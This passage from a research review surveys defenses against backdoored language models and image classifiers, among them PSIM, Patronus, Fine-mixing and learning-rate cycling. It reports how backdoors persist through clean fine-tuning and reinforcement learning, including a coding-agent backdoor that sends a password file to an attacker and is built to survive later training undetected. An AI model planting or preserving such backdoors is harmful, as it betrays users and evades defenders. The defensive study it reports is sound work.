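PSIM, a defense by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, uses the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. It leaves the victim's classifier unchanged and trains a second copy of the poisoned model as a detector. The victim assigns random labels to the clean training texts and fine-tunes the copy on them, normally with a PEFT method. The copy learns nothing reliable about sentiment, so its confidence on an ordinary review is close to 50%. The random labels don't affect the link between the trigger and the target label, so the copy's confidence on a triggered review remains very high. The victim rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds about 70%.

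For LoRA models on SST-2, this reduced the word trigger's ASR to 7.92% in BERT and to zero in RoBERTa and LLaMA. The syntactic trigger was harder to detect, and its ASR remained at 33.03% in BERT and 29.04% in LLaMA. The filter also rejects some ordinary inputs, which lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.34% in the sentence-trigger test. The backdoor stays in the classifier, so the victim has to run the filter on every input.

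The detector doesn't depend on limited fitting. When the team trained it with full fine-tuning, the word trigger's ASR in BERT was even lower, at 3.63%, but accuracy was also 1.4 points lower. Training all the weights on random labels evidently preserves a backdoor well enough for detection, perhaps because the model has no consistent task to learn that would overwrite it.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, looks for the trigger itself by searching for words that move many different texts to nearly the same place in the model's internal representation. The defender can then block inputs that contain those words and train the model to resist them. In tests on 15 pretrained models, the method detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors and reduced ASRs to about the level of clean models. Because it searches for particular words, it is better suited to inserted triggers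 than to triggers based on style or sentence structure.

### Higher learning rates and clean weights

If inherited backdoors survive because updates are weak, a higher learning rate should remove more of them. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found this in image classifiers. At a learning rate of 0.0001, backdoors still worked after 100 epochs of clean training. At 0.001, training gradually removed them. At 0.1, one epoch was enough, but the networks became less accurate.

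To preserve more accuracy, the team repeatedly raised the learning rate to 0.1 and lowered it to 0.0003, with much lower peaks later in training. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning left the blended trigger with an ASR of 97.8%. The cycling schedule, using the complete clean training set, reduced it to about 8%, with an accuracy of 93.7%. With a tenth of the data, the ASR was still 95.4%, and removing the backdoor required a peak of 0.3, which lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

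Sha and colleagues also compared training the whole network with training only its final classifier, an extreme case of limited fitting. In one test, the backdoor's ASR was 99.8% after training only the classifier and 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network. Their learning rates don't carry over to language models, which would probably lose most of their abilities at 0.1.

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses clean weights instead of large updates. It assumes the attacker fine-tunes the official version of BERT on poisoned data and publishes the result, so the victim can still download the clean original. The method keeps a random share of the backdoored weights, resets the others to their original values, and fine-tunes the mixture on 64 clean examples. On SST-2, keeping about a fifth of the backdoored weights worked best. A separate step resets 200 word embeddings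 that moved suspiciously far given how common the words are.

Across seven attacks on SST-2, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 16.64%, while accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. Fine-tuning on the 64 examples without mixing left the attack success rate at 100%. The original BERT reached only 76.10% accuracy when trained on those examples alone, so the victim does gain accuracy from using the attacker's model.

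Fine-mixing did worse on tasks that compare two sentences. For one sentence-level trigger on QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question, the ASR was still 86.02% with 64 clean examples. With 512 examples, the ASR fell to 21.85%, but accuracy was 10 points lower than the backdoored model's. Zhao, Gan and colleagues later tried Fine-mixing on larger models. In Vicuna, mixing followed by full fine-tuning left an ASR of 6.49%, and mixing followed by LoRA left 43.12%. In MPT-7B, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning, with an ASR of 9.68% compared with 12.87%.

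### Inherited backdoors in recent models

In one test in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data lowered an ordinary backdoor's ASR only from 100% to 70%. The paper also finds that methods designed to keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks help backdoors survive. The methods tested include mixing in old training data and freezing some parameters.

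Clean training removed more of the backdoor from the coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A comment in the code triggers the backdoor, which makes the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on real programming tasks then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

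One possible reason is that reinforcement learning changed the weights too little to overwrite what the model had already learned, though Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The first stage used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and could move each weight by up to about 0.15. Reinforcement learning took 150 steps at a learning rate of no more than 5×10⁻⁷. If each step was a single update, this stage could move each weight by at most 0.000075, about 2,000 times less.

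Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Continuing from near that point with examples the model had not seen lowered the ASR to 2%. These examples came from failed attempts at programming tasks, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. The team didn't check whether the agent remained as capable.

The backdoor in these agents was not designed to survive later training. When the attacker designed one for the 7-billion-parameter model to survive later clean training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74% after the first stage and 76% after reinforcement learning. This agent solved the same share of test tasks as one with the ordinary backdoor, so its performance would not reveal the attack.

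### Suspect weights and suspect data

Research on poisoned data favors small updates, while research on poisoned weights favors large ones, so someone who trusts neither the dataset nor the model gets opposite advice. A setting in between can fail against both threats, as ordinary LoRA did in separate experiments. BERT models trained with it often learned triggers from poisoned data and also kept triggers inherited from poisoned weights.

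RoRA could make matters worse if the fine-tuning data were also poisoned, because its last step enlarges whatever the update has learned, including a new trigger. Luong and Chen fine-tuned only on clean data, as did Zhao, Gan and colleagues, so they report no results for this case.

Fine-mixing comes closer to covering both kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it on official BERT models that they had fine-tuned on poisoned data, and a victim of data poisoning ends up with the same kind of model. Such a victim could also use Fine-mixing after training, given a few dozen trustworthy examples. It would not work if the only available copy of the pretrained model was poisoned.

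A user with a trusted dataset large enough for strong fine-tuning could first clean the model and then train it cautiously on the suspect data. However, the backdoor may return quickly in the second step. Sha and colleagues removed a backdoor from an image classifier, then trained it on data in which 10% of the images contained the same trigger. The ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a network that had never had the backdoor took seven epochs to reach a similar level. If language models behave the same way, and the same attacker supplied both the weights and the data, a stopping point that is safe for a model that never had the backdoor could be too late for a repaired one.
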